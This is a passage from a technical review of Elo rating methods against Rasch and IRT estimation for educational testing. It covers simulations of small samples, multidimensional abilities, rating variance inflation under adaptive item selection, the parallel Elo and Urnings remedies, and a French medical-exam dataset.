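Using JML as the standard also weakens the result, because JML has a bias that adding more people does not remove. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) calls JML inconsistent and uses conditional maximum likelihood instead. For adaptive tests, Verschoor, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-fly calibration in computerized adaptive testing*, consider marginal maximum likelihood the only known method that gives unbiased estimates. Elo could therefore agree with JML on rank order and also share its stretched scale. Kandemir and colleagues write that an earlier comparison of Elo's difficulties with JML's found "nearly identical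 outcomes", which is safer to read as describing the order of the items than the distances between them.

Pelanek's description suggests that the simulation matched students to items by true ability and difficulty. A platform has to match them by its current ratings, and Bolsinova and colleagues found that the spread of the ratings can then grow artificially over time.

### Small groups and short tests

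Morrison objected that earlier studies had often treated IRT estimates as the truth, even for small samples, where those estimates may be poor. The dissertation compares seven methods on simulated data, for which the true abilities are known. Groups of 50 or 150 people gave 5, 15 or 30 answers each, and every condition was repeated 500 times. Two of the four data generators produced test results in which everyone answered every item. One used the Rasch model and the other the two-parameter model, in which items also differ in discrimination. The remaining two produced games between randomly paired players, using the formulas of Elo and of Glicko, a chess rating system that gives each rating a deviation expressing its uncertainty. Because the true strengths were known, Morrison set this deviation close to zero. The Elo and Glicko games then gave the same correlations to three decimals, so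 there were effectively three generators.

The table gives the average results for abilities when 150 people took a test that followed the Rasch model. The Bayesian versions used almost flat priors, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Method | Correlation, 5 items | 15 items | 30 items | RMSE, 5 items | 15 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rasch | 0.681 | 0.853 | 0.917 | 0.797 | 0.547 | 0.415 |
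| Rasch | 0.677 | 0.849 | 0.915 | 0.802 | 0.555 | 0.420 |
| Proportion correct | 0.681 | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.797 | 0.549 | 0.420 |
| Elo | 0.674 | 0.843 | 0.904 | 0.806 | 0.564 | 0.446 |
| Two-parameter | 0.642 | 0.836 | 0.909 | 0.843 | 0.576 | 0.435 |
| Bayesian two-parameter | 0.578 | 0.829 | 0.908 | 0.914 | 0.587 | 0.437 |
| Glicko | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.807 |

The Bayesian Rasch model nearly reaches the ceiling at every length. Elo's correlations are only slightly lower, but a small difference between high correlations can correspond to many more answers. By the formula for the ceiling, the best possible method would need about 25 answers to reach the 0.904 that Elo reaches after 30.

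A constant K probably explains part of this gap. Morrison used basic Elo with the default chess constants and did not tune them. According to Morrison's review, Elo with a constant K did noticeably worse than a Rasch fit in Pelanek's earlier simulation, published in 2014. With an uncertainty function in place of the constant K, the correlations between the Elo and Rasch estimates were mostly above 0.99.

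Morrison was surprised that proportion correct did so well, but under the Rasch model no method can order people better than proportion correct when everyone answers the same items. Elo is supposed to do better when different people answer different items, and this design does not test that case.

The results for games are closer to that situation because each player met a different set of opponents. The table shows these results for 150 players who played 5, 15 or 30 games on average.

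| Method | Correlation, 5 games | 15 games | 30 games | RMSE, 5 games | 15 games | 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rasch | 0.638 | 0.842 | 0.914 | 0.851 | 0.567 | 0.423 |
| Rasch | 0.579 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.582 | 0.429 |
| Proportion of wins | 0.612 | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.591 | 0.446 |
| Elo | 0.641 | 0.829 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.589 | 0.455 |
| Two-parameter | 0.393 | 0.737 | 0.871 | 1.101 | 0.727 | 0.513 |
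| Bayesian two-parameter | 0.475 | 0.672 | 0.807 | 1.024 | 0.810 | 0.624 |
| Glicko | 0.623 | 0.743 | 0.760 | 0.869 | 0.718 | 0.695 |

After 5 games, Elo was clearly better than the ordinary Rasch fit and about as good as the Bayesian one. After 15 games, both Rasch methods were better than Elo. The proportion of wins was also competitive because players were paired randomly, so nobody consistently met stronger opponents than anybody else. The Rasch software could not process a player who had lost every game, so Morrison added two invented players to each data set, one who won all games and one who lost them all.

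The RMSE columns add almost no information beyond the correlations. Proportion correct runs from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.42 against true abilities in logits is possible only if Morrison first converted the estimates to a standard scale. If two sets of values each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their RMSE is √(2(1 − r)), where r is their correlation. For Glicko's 0.674 this formula gives 0.807, exactly the figure in the table for tests. For Elo's 0.904 it gives 0.438, close to the reported 0.446. Morrison found that the two measures correlated at −0.98 to −0.99. These RMSE values cannot show whether a method stretches the scale, because the conversion removes any stretching.

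Glicko's poor results are harder to explain. Its rating deviation helps when some players have many more games than others or when strength changes, and this simulation included neither condition. Morrison also suspected the default constants. The starting deviation of 350 chess points is 2 logits, twice the true spread of abilities. But Morrison acknowledged that earlier research found Glicko better than Elo and that the reason for the opposite result is unclear, so these figures are weak evidence against Glicko in general.

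The two-parameter models did badly because they estimate a discrimination as well as a difficulty for each item, and 50 or 150 answers per item are too few to estimate discrimination well. In the games, where each opponent counts as an item, there were only 5 to 30 answers per item, and the data contained no differences in discrimination.

The two-parameter models had an advantage on longer tests with more people and items that differed in discrimination. With 500 people and 30 such items, the Bayesian two-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.926, compared with 0.911 for the Rasch fit and 0.899 for Elo. Elo did almost as well when the data violated the Rasch model as when they fit it. With 150 people and 30 items, its correlation was 0.904 on Rasch data and 0.900 on two-parameter data.

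Adding people hardly changed the correlations for Elo or the Rasch methods. On 30 Rasch items, Elo's correlation was 0.907 with 50 people, 0.904 with 150 and 0.903 with 500. More people improve the estimates of item difficulty, but each person's ability is still estimated from the same number of answers. Morrison did not measure how well any method recovered the difficulties, so the study supports using Elo to rank people but does not test its use for calibration.

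Elo was also no faster than a Rasch fit at this scale. For 150 people and 30 items, Morrison's Elo code took about 1.9 seconds, the Rasch fit about 0.3 seconds, and the Bayesian Rasch model 2.4 minutes. The Bayesian Rasch model took 12 minutes on the 150-player games with 30 matches. These times depend on the software, but they suggest that refitting time matters mainly for large data sets or slow Bayesian methods.

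### Elo's first thirty answers

Morrison's Elo was already close to the Rasch methods after 5 answers. *On the Use of Elo Rating for Adaptive Assessment* (Antal, 2013) found a much larger early gap between Elo and IRT in an adaptive test. Antal simulated 1,000 examinees and a bank of 200 items with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 logits. The first five items were random, and after that each method chose the item with the most information at its current ability estimate. The IRT method re-estimated ability by maximum likelihood from all the answers so far, while Elo used a K of 0.4. Both methods treated the difficulties as known.

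| Test length | Mean gap between IRT and Elo abilities, in logits | Standard deviation of the gap | IRT standard error that Antal reports | Smallest standard error possible under the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Antal concluded that IRT estimates ability faster and recommended Elo for practice systems, where measuring quickly matters less. Elo starts more slowly because of the size of K. With well-matched items, maximum likelihood works like Elo with a K of 4/n at the nth answer, which is 2 at the second answer and 0.4 at the tenth. Elo with a constant K of 0.4 takes smaller steps than maximum likelihood before the tenth answer and larger ones after it. An uncertainty function like Pelanek's would remove most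 of that delay.

The simulation does not show which method was more accurate. Antal generated each examinee's sequence of answers in advance with a uniform random number generator and used the same sequence for both methods, even though the methods then chose different items. The answers apparently did not depend on the examinee's ability or the item's difficulty, so there was no true ability to compare the estimates with. The gap of 0.18 after 30 items measures only how far the two calculations differ on the same random sequence.

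The last column of the table raises another doubt, because all of Antal's standard errors are below the minimum possible under the Rasch model. One answer carries at most 0.25 units of information, so the standard error after n answers cannot be less than 2/√n. The errors may be too small because the IRT software used a steeper curve than the Elo formula, for instance by including the scaling constant of 1.7 that is common in IRT. Part of the gap between the methods would then be a difference in scale.

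### Tests that measure several abilities

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, tested the recovery of item difficulties, which Morrison had left out, and measured RMSE on the original scale. Each simulated examinee had three abilities. In multidimensional IRT, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of the abilities that the item requires, minus its difficulty. In one set of 90 items, every item required a single ability, and in the other, 81 items required two and 9 required one. Groups of 150, 200 or 250 examinees answered all 90 items in random order, and the researchers repeated every condition 500 times.

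The Elo method, MELO, computes the expected result from the sum of the abilities, then updates the item's difficulty and all three abilities. An ability that the item does not require changes by only a fraction of the full step. Items and examinees have separate uncertainty functions. The table compares MELO's RMSE for item difficulty, in logits, with that of a multidimensional IRT fit.

| Abilities per item | Correlation between abilities | Elo, 150 people | IRT, 150 people | Elo, 250 people | IRT, 250 people |
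|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.168 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.168 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.234 | 0.228 | 0.187 | 0.177 |
| Mostly two | 0 | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.183 |
| Mostly two | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.196 |
| Mostly two | 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.265 | 0.216 | 0.205 |

IRT was more accurate in most conditions, and its advantage generally grew with sample size. In the first row, which is closest to an ordinary Rasch test, Elo with 250 people (0.190) did about as well as IRT with 200 (0.187). Elo had lower error than IRT only when groups were small and items had two abilities, and the difference was clear only at a correlation of 0.8.

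The IRT software often failed to converge when the three abilities correlated at 0.8, probably because such similar abilities are hard to tell apart. For items that measured one ability, it met its convergence criteria in only 26% to 37% of the repetitions and gave no usable estimates in 11% to 15%. For items that measured two abilities, it converged in 51% to 71%. Elo has no convergence criteria and always produces an estimate, and its RMSE barely changed as the correlation rose. This advantage does not apply when Elo is compared with a one-dimensional Rasch model, which does not have to separate correlated abilities.

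Much of Elo's extra error came from rating the few items with a difficulty above 2 as too easy. A set of 90 normally distributed difficulties contains about two such items. Every item started at 0, and the search for good settings had produced item functions with a/b ratios of 8.8 for one ability and 6.6 for two. The ideal ratio is about 11 for an item that only 10% of people answer correctly, so the steps shrank too soon. Zhang and colleagues argue that this error preserves the order of the items, which is enough for screening new items or providing starting values for a later IRT fit. The error would matter more in a system that used the difficulties to predict success, and a correlation would barely reflect it.

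The gap was wider for the ability estimates. When items needed two uncorrelated abilities, the RMSE with 250 people was 0.509 for Elo and 0.379 for IRT. Elo passed 48% of each update on to abilities that the item did not measure, which reduces error if the abilities are correlated and adds error if they are not. At a correlation of 0.8, Elo had the lower RMSE, 0.360 against 0.380.

Both methods had an advantage they would not have with real data. The IRT model was the same one that had generated the answers, including which item required which ability. Zhang and colleagues chose Elo's five constants from 500 random candidates by comparing the estimates with the true values. They validated the best settings on new samples, but these came from the same model. The results are a fair estimate of how well a tuned Elo can perform, but they are probably optimistic for a platform that has to guess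 its constants.

*A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) uses the abbreviation MELO for a different method, which also tracks several abilities but updates each one as if the item required that ability alone. In 2025, Vermeiren, Hofman and Bolsinova compared this method with MERS in *Evaluating multidimensional extensions of the Elo rating systems for tracking ability*. MERS computes the expected result from all the abilities together, as the 2026 method does. The study simulated 1,000 people with three abilities and 600 items that each required two of those abilities, weighted equally. Each person answered 3,000 randomly chosen items, K was constant, and each condition ran 500 times.

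With K at 0.2, MERS ended close to the true abilities, with a small outward bias like that of ordinary Elo. The 2019 MELO settled faster, but its ratings were too low for strong students and too high for weak ones. To see why, suppose a student has abilities of 2, 0 and 0. An item that needs the first two has log-odds of 1 minus its difficulty, so a method that credits the result to the first ability alone will rate that ability at about 1. In general, the rating approaches half of the ability being rated plus a quarter of each of the others. It would then correlate 0.96 with the true ability if the abilities correlate at 0.8, and 0.82 if they are independent. Vermeiren and colleagues found that the correlation exceeded 0.95 only when the abilities correlated at 0.8, and never passed 0.96.

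MERS ratings correlated almost perfectly with the true abilities, but Vermeiren and colleagues first averaged the ratings over the 500 repetitions and the last 400 rounds, which removes the random fluctuation that a constant K causes. Ratings from a single round of one repetition would correlate less. The study did not include an IRT fit, so it compares the Elo variants with each other but not with batch estimation.

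The methods differed much less in prediction error. Over the last 800 rounds, the mean squared error of the predicted answers was 0.1489 for MERS, 0.1504 for the 2019 MELO and 0.1516 for a one-dimensional Elo that ignored the three abilities. The 2019 MELO predicted better than MERS during the first 45 to 50 rounds, because MERS took longer to move away from its starting values. In another test, the researchers gave the algorithms the wrong abilities for 30% of the items. MERS then underestimated strong students, but it still had less bias, a better rank order and slightly better predictions than the other two.

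## Simulations in which difficulty is learned while items are chosen adaptively

A new platform usually has to estimate its items' difficulties while already using those estimates to choose each student's next item. The simulations by Pelanek and Antal left out part of this problem, since Pelanek seems to have matched students to items by their true values and Antal treated the difficulties as known. Bolsinova and colleagues simulated a system that matches students to items by their current ratings and updates both ratings after every answer. With a constant K, the ratings of strong students and hard items keep drifting upwards, and those of weak students and easy items keep drifting downwards, as long as students keep answering. Researchers call this rating variance inflation.

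### Four kinds of system

The simulation had 1,000 students and 200 items. Each student answered one item at each of 1,000 time points, so items averaged 5,000 answers each. The answers followed the Rasch model, and abilities and difficulties stayed fixed. The difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the abilities a standard deviation of 1, so that nearly every student had enough items above and below their level. The simulation ran 500 times. Averaging a student's rating over the 500 runs removes the random fluctuation and leaves the systematic error.

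Two kinds of system used the true item difficulties and updated only the abilities with Elo. The other two started every item at 0 and used Elo to update both difficulties and abilities. Items were selected either at random or adaptively. Adaptive selection was a weighted random draw that gave the most weight to an item on which the student would have the target chance of success. An item half a logit easier or harder than that had about 61% as much weight. In the baseline condition, K was 0.3 and the target was 70%, so the most likely choice was an item rated 0.85 logits below the student.

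| Difficulties | Selection | Do the ratings settle? | Systematic error in abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Random | Yes | Small, outward |
| Known | Adaptive | Yes | Small, too low for everyone |
| Updated | Random | Yes | Outward, 0.064 logits on average |
| Updated | Adaptive | No | Outward, keeps growing |

The outward bias under random selection is expected from the curvature of the logistic function. Updating the difficulties increases this bias and raises the average variance of a student's rating to 0.168, compared with 0.155 from the formula for known difficulties.

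When difficulties are known and items are chosen adaptively, the bias changes sign. The system picks items to fit the student's rating, so an error in the rating leaves the expected result near 70% but changes the student's true chance of success. A rating that is too high leads to harder items, and because the curve is steeper below 70% than above it, the true chance falls by more than it would rise if the rating were too low by the same amount. On average, the student therefore fails slightly more often than expected, and the rating settles a little too low. The formula for the outward bias applies with its sign reversed, which gives about −0.03 logits at a K of 0.3. At a target of 50% the curve has no bend, and Bolsinova and colleagues found hardly any bias there.

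Ratings took longer to settle when items were easier. When difficulties were known, students needed about 50% more answers at a target success rate of 90% than at 70%. Lowering K from 0.3 to 0.2 caused roughly the same delay. A platform that wants to encourage students with easy items can use a larger K to make up for this, but the ratings will then fluctuate more.

### Why the ratings drift apart

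The drift arises when the system chooses items by ratings that contain errors, because those errors then influence which answers it collects. Matching strong students with hard items does not cause the drift by itself. When Bolsinova and colleagues let the system choose items by the true abilities and difficulties, the spread of the ratings remained stable.

On a platform that aims for 50% success, a student whose true ability and current rating are both 2 is given items rated near 2. Some of these items have a true difficulty of 2, some are overrated and have a true difficulty of 1.7, and some are underrated and have a true difficulty of 2.3. Most items lie nearer the middle of the scale, so items of 1.7 are more common than items of 2.3, and the student sees more overrated items than underrated ones. If the errors in the item ratings have a variance of 0.155 and the true difficulties have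 a standard deviation of 1.5, items rated 2 have an average true difficulty of 1.87. The student gets about 53% of them right instead of the expected 50%, so the student's rating drifts above 2.

A hard item's rating also rises. It is given to students with high ratings, and more of them are overrated than underrated because truly strong students are scarce. These students therefore fail more often than the formula expects. At the bottom of the scale, weak students tend to receive underrated items and easy items tend to go to underrated students, so the ratings of both fall.

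Elo normally corrects its own errors, but matching errors in student and item ratings cancel out in its predictions. Suppose a student and an item both have a true value of 2 and a rating of 2.5. The formula correctly predicts a 50% chance of success, so no number of answers from this pair would show that both ratings are too high. Answers from students of ability 0 could reveal the item's error, because the formula gives them a 7.6% chance of success when the true chance is 11.9%, but an adaptive system almost never collects such answers. In the simulation, the average error kept growing both for items given to strong students and for students who met hard items. When difficulties are known, overrated students still receive hard items too often, but the item ratings cannot rise with theirs, so the scale does not drift.

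A larger K made the drift faster, as expected if errors in the ratings drive it. The drift was also fastest at a target of 50%, where answers carry the most information. This is probably partly because ratings move more when the outcome is less certain. The average size of an update is 2Kp(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so it is 0.5K at a target of 50% and 0.18K at 90%.

Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, had already shown the effect in a smaller system of 200 players and 50 items, with a K of 0.25, a success rate of about 50% and every rating starting at 0. The variance of the ratings grew from zero, passed the true variance after about a fifth of the run and kept growing. The ratings had the right spread for a while, but the operators of a real platform couldn't tell when, because they don't know the true spread.

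The drift preserves the order of students and items, so a platform can still rank them. However, a rise in a strong student's rating over two years could be learning or inflation, and a widening gap between strong and weak students could be an artefact. *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* (Bolsinova, Brinkhuis and colleagues, 2022) reports that predicted chances above 50% also become too high and those below 50% too low, which makes later choices of items worse.

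### Parallel Elo

One way to break the loop would be to choose items by old ratings, whose errors have nothing to do with the current ones. Ratings change so gradually that this often means going back more than a hundred answers, by which time the student may have learned something. Bolsinova and colleagues propose instead to keep two sets of ratings, which they call parallel Elo:

1. Give every student and every item two ratings, A and B.
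2. For a student's odd-numbered answers, choose the item by comparing the student's B rating with the items' B ratings.
3. Calculate the expected result from the A ratings, and update only the A ratings of the student and the item, with the usual Elo rule.
4. For even-numbered answers, swap the roles of A and B.

An error in a student's A rating no longer affects which items update that rating. It does affect the choice of items for B, but B's errors are independent of A's. Students and items both need two ratings. If only the items had two, the single student rating would link the two sets of item ratings and the inflation would remain.

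In the baseline condition, with twice as many answers as before, the ratings stabilized. The average bias was 0.072 logits, against 0.064 for ordinary Elo with random selection, and the average variance was 0.170 against 0.168. For reports to students and teachers, the platform can average A and B, which uses the answers behind both ratings. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.29 logits, compared with 0.41 for a single rating. The correlation between A and B across students also provides a measure of the ratings' reliability, which ordinary Elo lacks.

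### Urnings

The other remedy changes the rating itself. *Urnings* (Bolsinova, Maris and colleagues, 2021) represents each student and item by an urn of n balls, some green and the rest red. The share of green balls in a student's urn stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), the chance that the student would get an item of difficulty 0 right. The share in an item's urn stands for the same function of the item's difficulty.

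The idea rests on a game that reproduces the Rasch model. One ball is drawn from the student's urn and one from the item's urn, and the draw is repeated until the two colours differ. The answer is correct if the student's ball is green. For a student of ability 0 and an item of difficulty 0.5, the proportions of green balls in their urns are 0.5 and 0.622, and the student has a 37.8% chance of a correct answer, the same as under the Rasch formula.

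Elo subtracts the expected result from the actual one. Urnings subtracts a simulated result, which is always 0 or 1. The version in the 2025 comparison works as follows:

1. After a correct answer, add a green ball to the student's urn and a red ball to the item's urn. After a wrong answer, do the reverse.
2. Play the game with the enlarged urns until the colours differ, and take those two balls out, so that each urn has n balls again.
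3. Compare the chance that the system would choose this item for this student under the new urns with the chance under the old ones. If it has risen or stayed the same, keep the new urns.
4. If it has fallen, keep the new urns with a probability equal to the new chance divided by the old one. Otherwise restore the urns as they were before the answer.

Suppose both urns have 32 balls, 16 of them green, and the student answers correctly. The student's urn now has 17 green balls out of 33 and the item's has 16. The game has a 53% chance of producing another correct answer, which removes the two added balls and leaves both ratings unchanged. It has a 47% chance of producing a wrong answer, in which case the student ends with 17 green balls out of 32, a rise of 0.125 logits, subject to the acceptance step.

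The acceptance step removes the inflation by rejecting some of the updates that would make the same pairing less likely in future, which cancels the errors' influence on which items are chosen. Bolsinova and colleagues (2021) tested this on 1,000 players and 100 million games, with urns of 100 balls and a preference for opponents with similar ratings. With the correction, the ratings stayed within the expected margins and correlated 0.978 with the true values. Without it, the urn ratings inflated just as Elo ratings do, with weak players rated too low and strong players too high.

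Urnings also has a known error distribution. Once a student's ability is stable, the number of green balls very nearly follows a binomial distribution with n trials, so the standard error of the green share is √(π(1 − π)/n), where π is the true share. Hofman and colleagues checked this with 500 players, 100 items and adaptive selection. The 95% confidence interval contained the true value for 95.2% of the players and 92% of the items, and the spread of the ratings stayed stable. When they abruptly changed one player's true ability, the rating came within the margin of error of the new value after 93 answers.

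### Bias and speed compared

To compare the two remedies fairly, Bolsinova and colleagues set the urn size at 32 balls, which makes Urnings about as accurate as parallel Elo with a K of 0.3. This fits the formula for constant K, under which an Elo rating with that K is about as precise as a maximum likelihood estimate from 31 answers.

The Urnings converged to the true values, while the parallel Elo ratings kept their outward bias. Elo moved towards the true values faster, but it took longer to settle because its bias put the final value further from the starting point. The mean hitting time, the number of answers before a student's average rating first comes within 0.01 logits of its final value, was 512.2 for parallel Elo and 456.1 for Urnings. For a platform that needs roughly correct ratings soon, Elo's early speed matters more than how long it takes to come within 0.01 logits of the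 final value.

Elo starts faster because it takes larger steps. After a correct answer to an evenly matched item, Elo with a K of 0.3 always moves the student up by 0.15 logits. In the example with 32 balls, Urnings moves the student by 0.125 logits in 47% of cases, or 0.06 on average. The simulated result adds randomness, so Urnings has to take smaller steps to reach the same precision.

Both remedies are slow, with hitting times about five times that of ordinary Elo with updated difficulties and random selection. Parallel Elo gives each rating only half the answers, which accounts for a factor of about two. Much of the remaining slowdown probably comes from the matching, because answers from closely matched pairs contain little information about the distance between the two ends of the scale.

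### How adaptive selection starves some items

Bolsinova and colleagues gave every item thousands of answers, but the second simulation by Zhang and colleagues had only 36,000 answers to 180 items, an average of 200 each. The examinees again had three abilities, now correlated at 0.5, and Elo again had separate uncertainty functions for items and people. The number of people ranged from 300, who answered 120 items each, to 600, who answered 60 each. Each person began with random items and then received those on which they had closest to a 50% chance of success, with some balancing across the three abilities. The researchers varied the share of adaptive items from none to all. The table gives the RMSE of the difficulties in logits.

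| Adaptive share | One ability per item, 300 people | One ability per item, 600 people | Half the items need two abilities, 300 people | Half the items need two abilities, 600 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| One third | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| Half | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.189 |
| Two thirds | 0.223 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.186 |
| All | 0.422 | 0.562 | 0.230 | 0.202 |

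When each item needed one ability, full adaptivity more than doubled the error, and with 600 people the error tripled. Between 12% and 16% of the items received fewer than 100 answers, while none did under random selection. These items had the largest errors, and the rank correlation between an item's number of answers and the size of its error was −0.67 to −0.71. Shorter tests increased the error further, probably because a person's ability was still uncertain for most of the test, so the system often chose the wrong items.

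Easy items looked too easy and hard items too hard, as in rating variance inflation. This bias fits the feedback between errors and item selection better than it fits Zhang and colleagues' statement that full adaptivity left the extreme items near their starting value of 0. Items left near 0 would look too moderate.

This result matters because K shrank as each item received more answers. In the function Zhang and colleagues used for these items, K starts at 1.38 and falls to 0.16 after 50 answers and 0.04 after 200. The first few answers to each item therefore changed its rating a lot, when almost nothing was known about the people who gave them. The smaller K later preserves any distortion that has built up. Starting with random items avoids much of this, and a test that was half random had an error of only 0.204 with 300 people.

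Items that need two abilities were less vulnerable. The system matches them to the sum of the two abilities, which has three times the variance of a single ability when the correlation is 0.5. More people are a good match for the very hard and very easy items, so these items get more answers. In the pool of two-ability items, choosing more items adaptively steadily improved the ability estimates, and for 300 people the RMSE fell from 0.384 with random items to 0.358 with full adaptivity. In the single-ability pool, full adaptivity raised the RMSE from 0.365 to 0.476.

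### Why Elo can still match joint maximum likelihood

These findings may be compatible with Pelanek's simulation, in which Elo and JML agreed closely under adaptive selection. They agreed on the order of the items, which stays the same even while the scale is stretching. If Pelanek matched students by their true abilities, the mechanism that drives the inflation was also absent. His students gave at most 100 answers each, against 1,000 in the simulation by Bolsinova and colleagues, and his K shrank.

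JML is also an unreliable benchmark under adaptive selection. Verschoor and colleagues simulated an adaptive test of 20 items per student from a pool of 300, and recalibrated the pool after every student. The uncorrected JML difficulties were so biased that the researchers dropped the method after one round and kept a version that rescales the estimates using 20 items of known difficulty. Marginal maximum likelihood also stretched the scale after an average of 200 answers per item, although in theory adaptive selection does not bias it, and the same 20 items corrected nearly all of the error. Adaptive selection can thus distort batch estimates as well as Elo ratings, and a small set of items with trusted difficulties can help correct both.

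In that simulation Elo erred in the opposite direction, compressing the difficulties strongly towards the middle. After 1,000 answers per item its RMSE was still 0.351 logits, which the corrected JML reached after about 70. Verschoor and colleagues say only that K decreased with the number of answers. A K that shrinks too quickly would produce this compression, especially as every new item started at 0 and many of the true difficulties were near −3 or 3. The test also chose items by a likelihood estimate of ability instead of an Elo rating, and gave priority to items with few answers. The direction of Elo's error therefore depends on whether the starting value or the selection of items based on errors in their estimates has the larger effect.

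On a large platform, both effects may be small for items long in use. Their K is tiny, so their ratings hardly move and the system comes close to the one with known difficulties, where the ratings settled. *Balancing stability and flexibility* (Vermeiren, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that K in Math Garden is 0.0075 when the ratings are certain and at most five times that when one is uncertain. The comparison with 0.3 is rough because Math Garden also scores speed, but the gap is large enough to explain why its spread of abilities grew by only about 3% in four years.

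That explanation has not been tested directly, since Bolsinova and colleagues used a constant K for students and items in all four kinds of system. They also did not simulate learning, limits on how often an item may appear, or answers that depart from the Rasch model. They expect exposure limits to reduce the drift and some of the other complications to make Elo perform worse. They compared parallel Elo with Urnings only in the baseline condition, and they did not fit a Rasch model to the same answers.

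Stored data from platforms that used Elo cannot show how well Urnings works in practice. The acceptance step in Urnings needs the exact probability of selecting each item given the current urns, but those platforms selected items by Elo ratings. Hofman and colleagues had to leave this step out when they applied Urnings to several years of Math Garden answers.

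## Comparisons on real student answers

Real students' true abilities are unknown, so researchers run Elo and a batch model on the same answers and check how closely their estimates agree, or how well each predicts answers that neither method has used. In the largest such comparison, *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System*, Kandemir and colleagues ran Elo and a logistic regression on six months of practice by French medical students, then used both to predict the students' answers in a mock exam.

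### Six months of practice and a mock exam

French medical faculties hold their exams on the platform, and students use its question bank to prepare for the national exam at the end of their sixth year. The 8,616 students in the study were sixth-years who took a mock version of that exam in March 2021. During practice they picked the specialties and question types. The platform usually drew the questions at random, and students almost never saw the same one twice.

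Kandemir and colleagues dropped every question with fewer than 100 answers. This removed 79% of the questions but only 17% of the answers, leaving 22.3 million answers to 74,704 questions, or about 300 per question and 2,600 per student. The dropped questions averaged about 16 answers each. The comparison therefore excludes rarely answered questions, where Elo and a joint fit would probably differ most.

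The mock exam had 372 questions that no student had met in practice, so the practice data contained no information about their difficulty. The researchers therefore split the students at random. The fitting data included both practice and exam answers for 60% of them, but only practice answers for the other 40%, 3,447 students. Each method could then estimate every exam question's difficulty from the answers of about 5,200 students, and every student's ability from practice. The researchers tested how well each method predicted the 1.27 million exam answers of the 3,447 students.

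### A separate ability for each specialty

Each question has tags for one or more of 31 medical specialties, 1.58 on average. The model has a separate ability for each student in each specialty, and a difficulty for each question and each specialty. For a question with several tags, it averages the student's abilities in those specialties. It then subtracts the question's difficulty and the average difficulty of those specialties, and puts the result into the Rasch formula.

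The guessing correction is the usual one when a question has a single right option. If several options may be right, a student can tick any combination of at least one. Five options give 31 combinations, so a guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

After an answer, the question's difficulty changes according to the averaged prediction. The student's rating in each tagged specialty changes by the rule from *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems*, which computes the expected result as if the question belonged to that specialty alone. Suppose a student rated 1 in cardiology and 0 in neurology answers a question with both tags, all difficulties are 0, and guessing is impossible. The expected result is 0.73 for cardiology and 0.50 for neurology. A correct answer raises the two ratings by 0.27K and 0.50K, and a wrong one lowers them by 0.73K and 0.50K. Either way,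 the gap between the ratings shrinks by 0.23K, even if the student really is better at cardiology. This shrinkage produces the blending of abilities that Vermeiren and colleagues found when they simulated the rule.

Separate abilities improve predictions only a little. *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model* compared Elo with separate abilities to ordinary Elo on three sets of answers from an algebra tutoring program, with 575 to 1,840 students each. It measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Separate abilities raised the AUC from 0.726 to 0.750, from 0.687 to 0.695 and from 0.676 to 0.712.

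### Equal predictions from different abilities

The table gives the results for the mock exam. RMSE here measures the gap between the predicted probability and the answer, scored 0 or 1.

| Method | AUC | RMSE | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, starting at 0 | 0.812 | 0.419 | 73.7% |
| Elo, starting from the previous year's estimates | 0.813 | 0.418 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.811 | 0.419 | 73.6% |

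For practical purposes, the three methods predicted equally well. Estimating difficulty was fairly easy on this exam, though, because about 5,200 students answered every question. The proportion of correct answers would also have ordered the questions well under these conditions, but Kandemir and colleagues did not include it as a baseline.

The difficulty estimates from Elo and the regression correlated at 0.97, and the ability estimates at 0.86. One reason for the gap is that there was less data per student than per question. A question had about 300 answers on average, while a student had roughly 130 in each specialty, and far fewer in unpopular ones. Sixth-year medical students are also a selected group, so their abilities may differ less than the questions' difficulties do. If so, errors of the same size would lower the correlation for ability more than the one for difficulty.

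The two methods also weight a student's answers differently. The regression estimates one ability per specialty for each student over the whole six months, so an answer from September counts as much as one from March. In Elo, the weight depends on K. If K shrinks separately in each specialty, then after 130 answers the fifth answer still counts almost three times as much as the latest, because the early steps were larger. If ability stayed constant, the methods would agree apart from noise, but students were studying throughout. Regressions on two successive years gave difficulties that correlated 0.98 and abilities that correlated only 0.54. Noise is part of the reason abilities correlated less, but much of the difference is probably real change in ability.

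A third reason is that Elo's update rule pulls a student's ratings in jointly tagged specialties towards each other, whereas the regression fits them all together and can keep them apart.

### Starting from the previous year's estimates

Ratings that start at 0 predict poorly until answers accumulate, so Kandemir and colleagues tested Elo with starting values from the regression. They fitted the regression to answers from 2019–20 and used its estimates for the 47,579 questions and 8,239 students that appeared in both years. All other questions and students started at 0.

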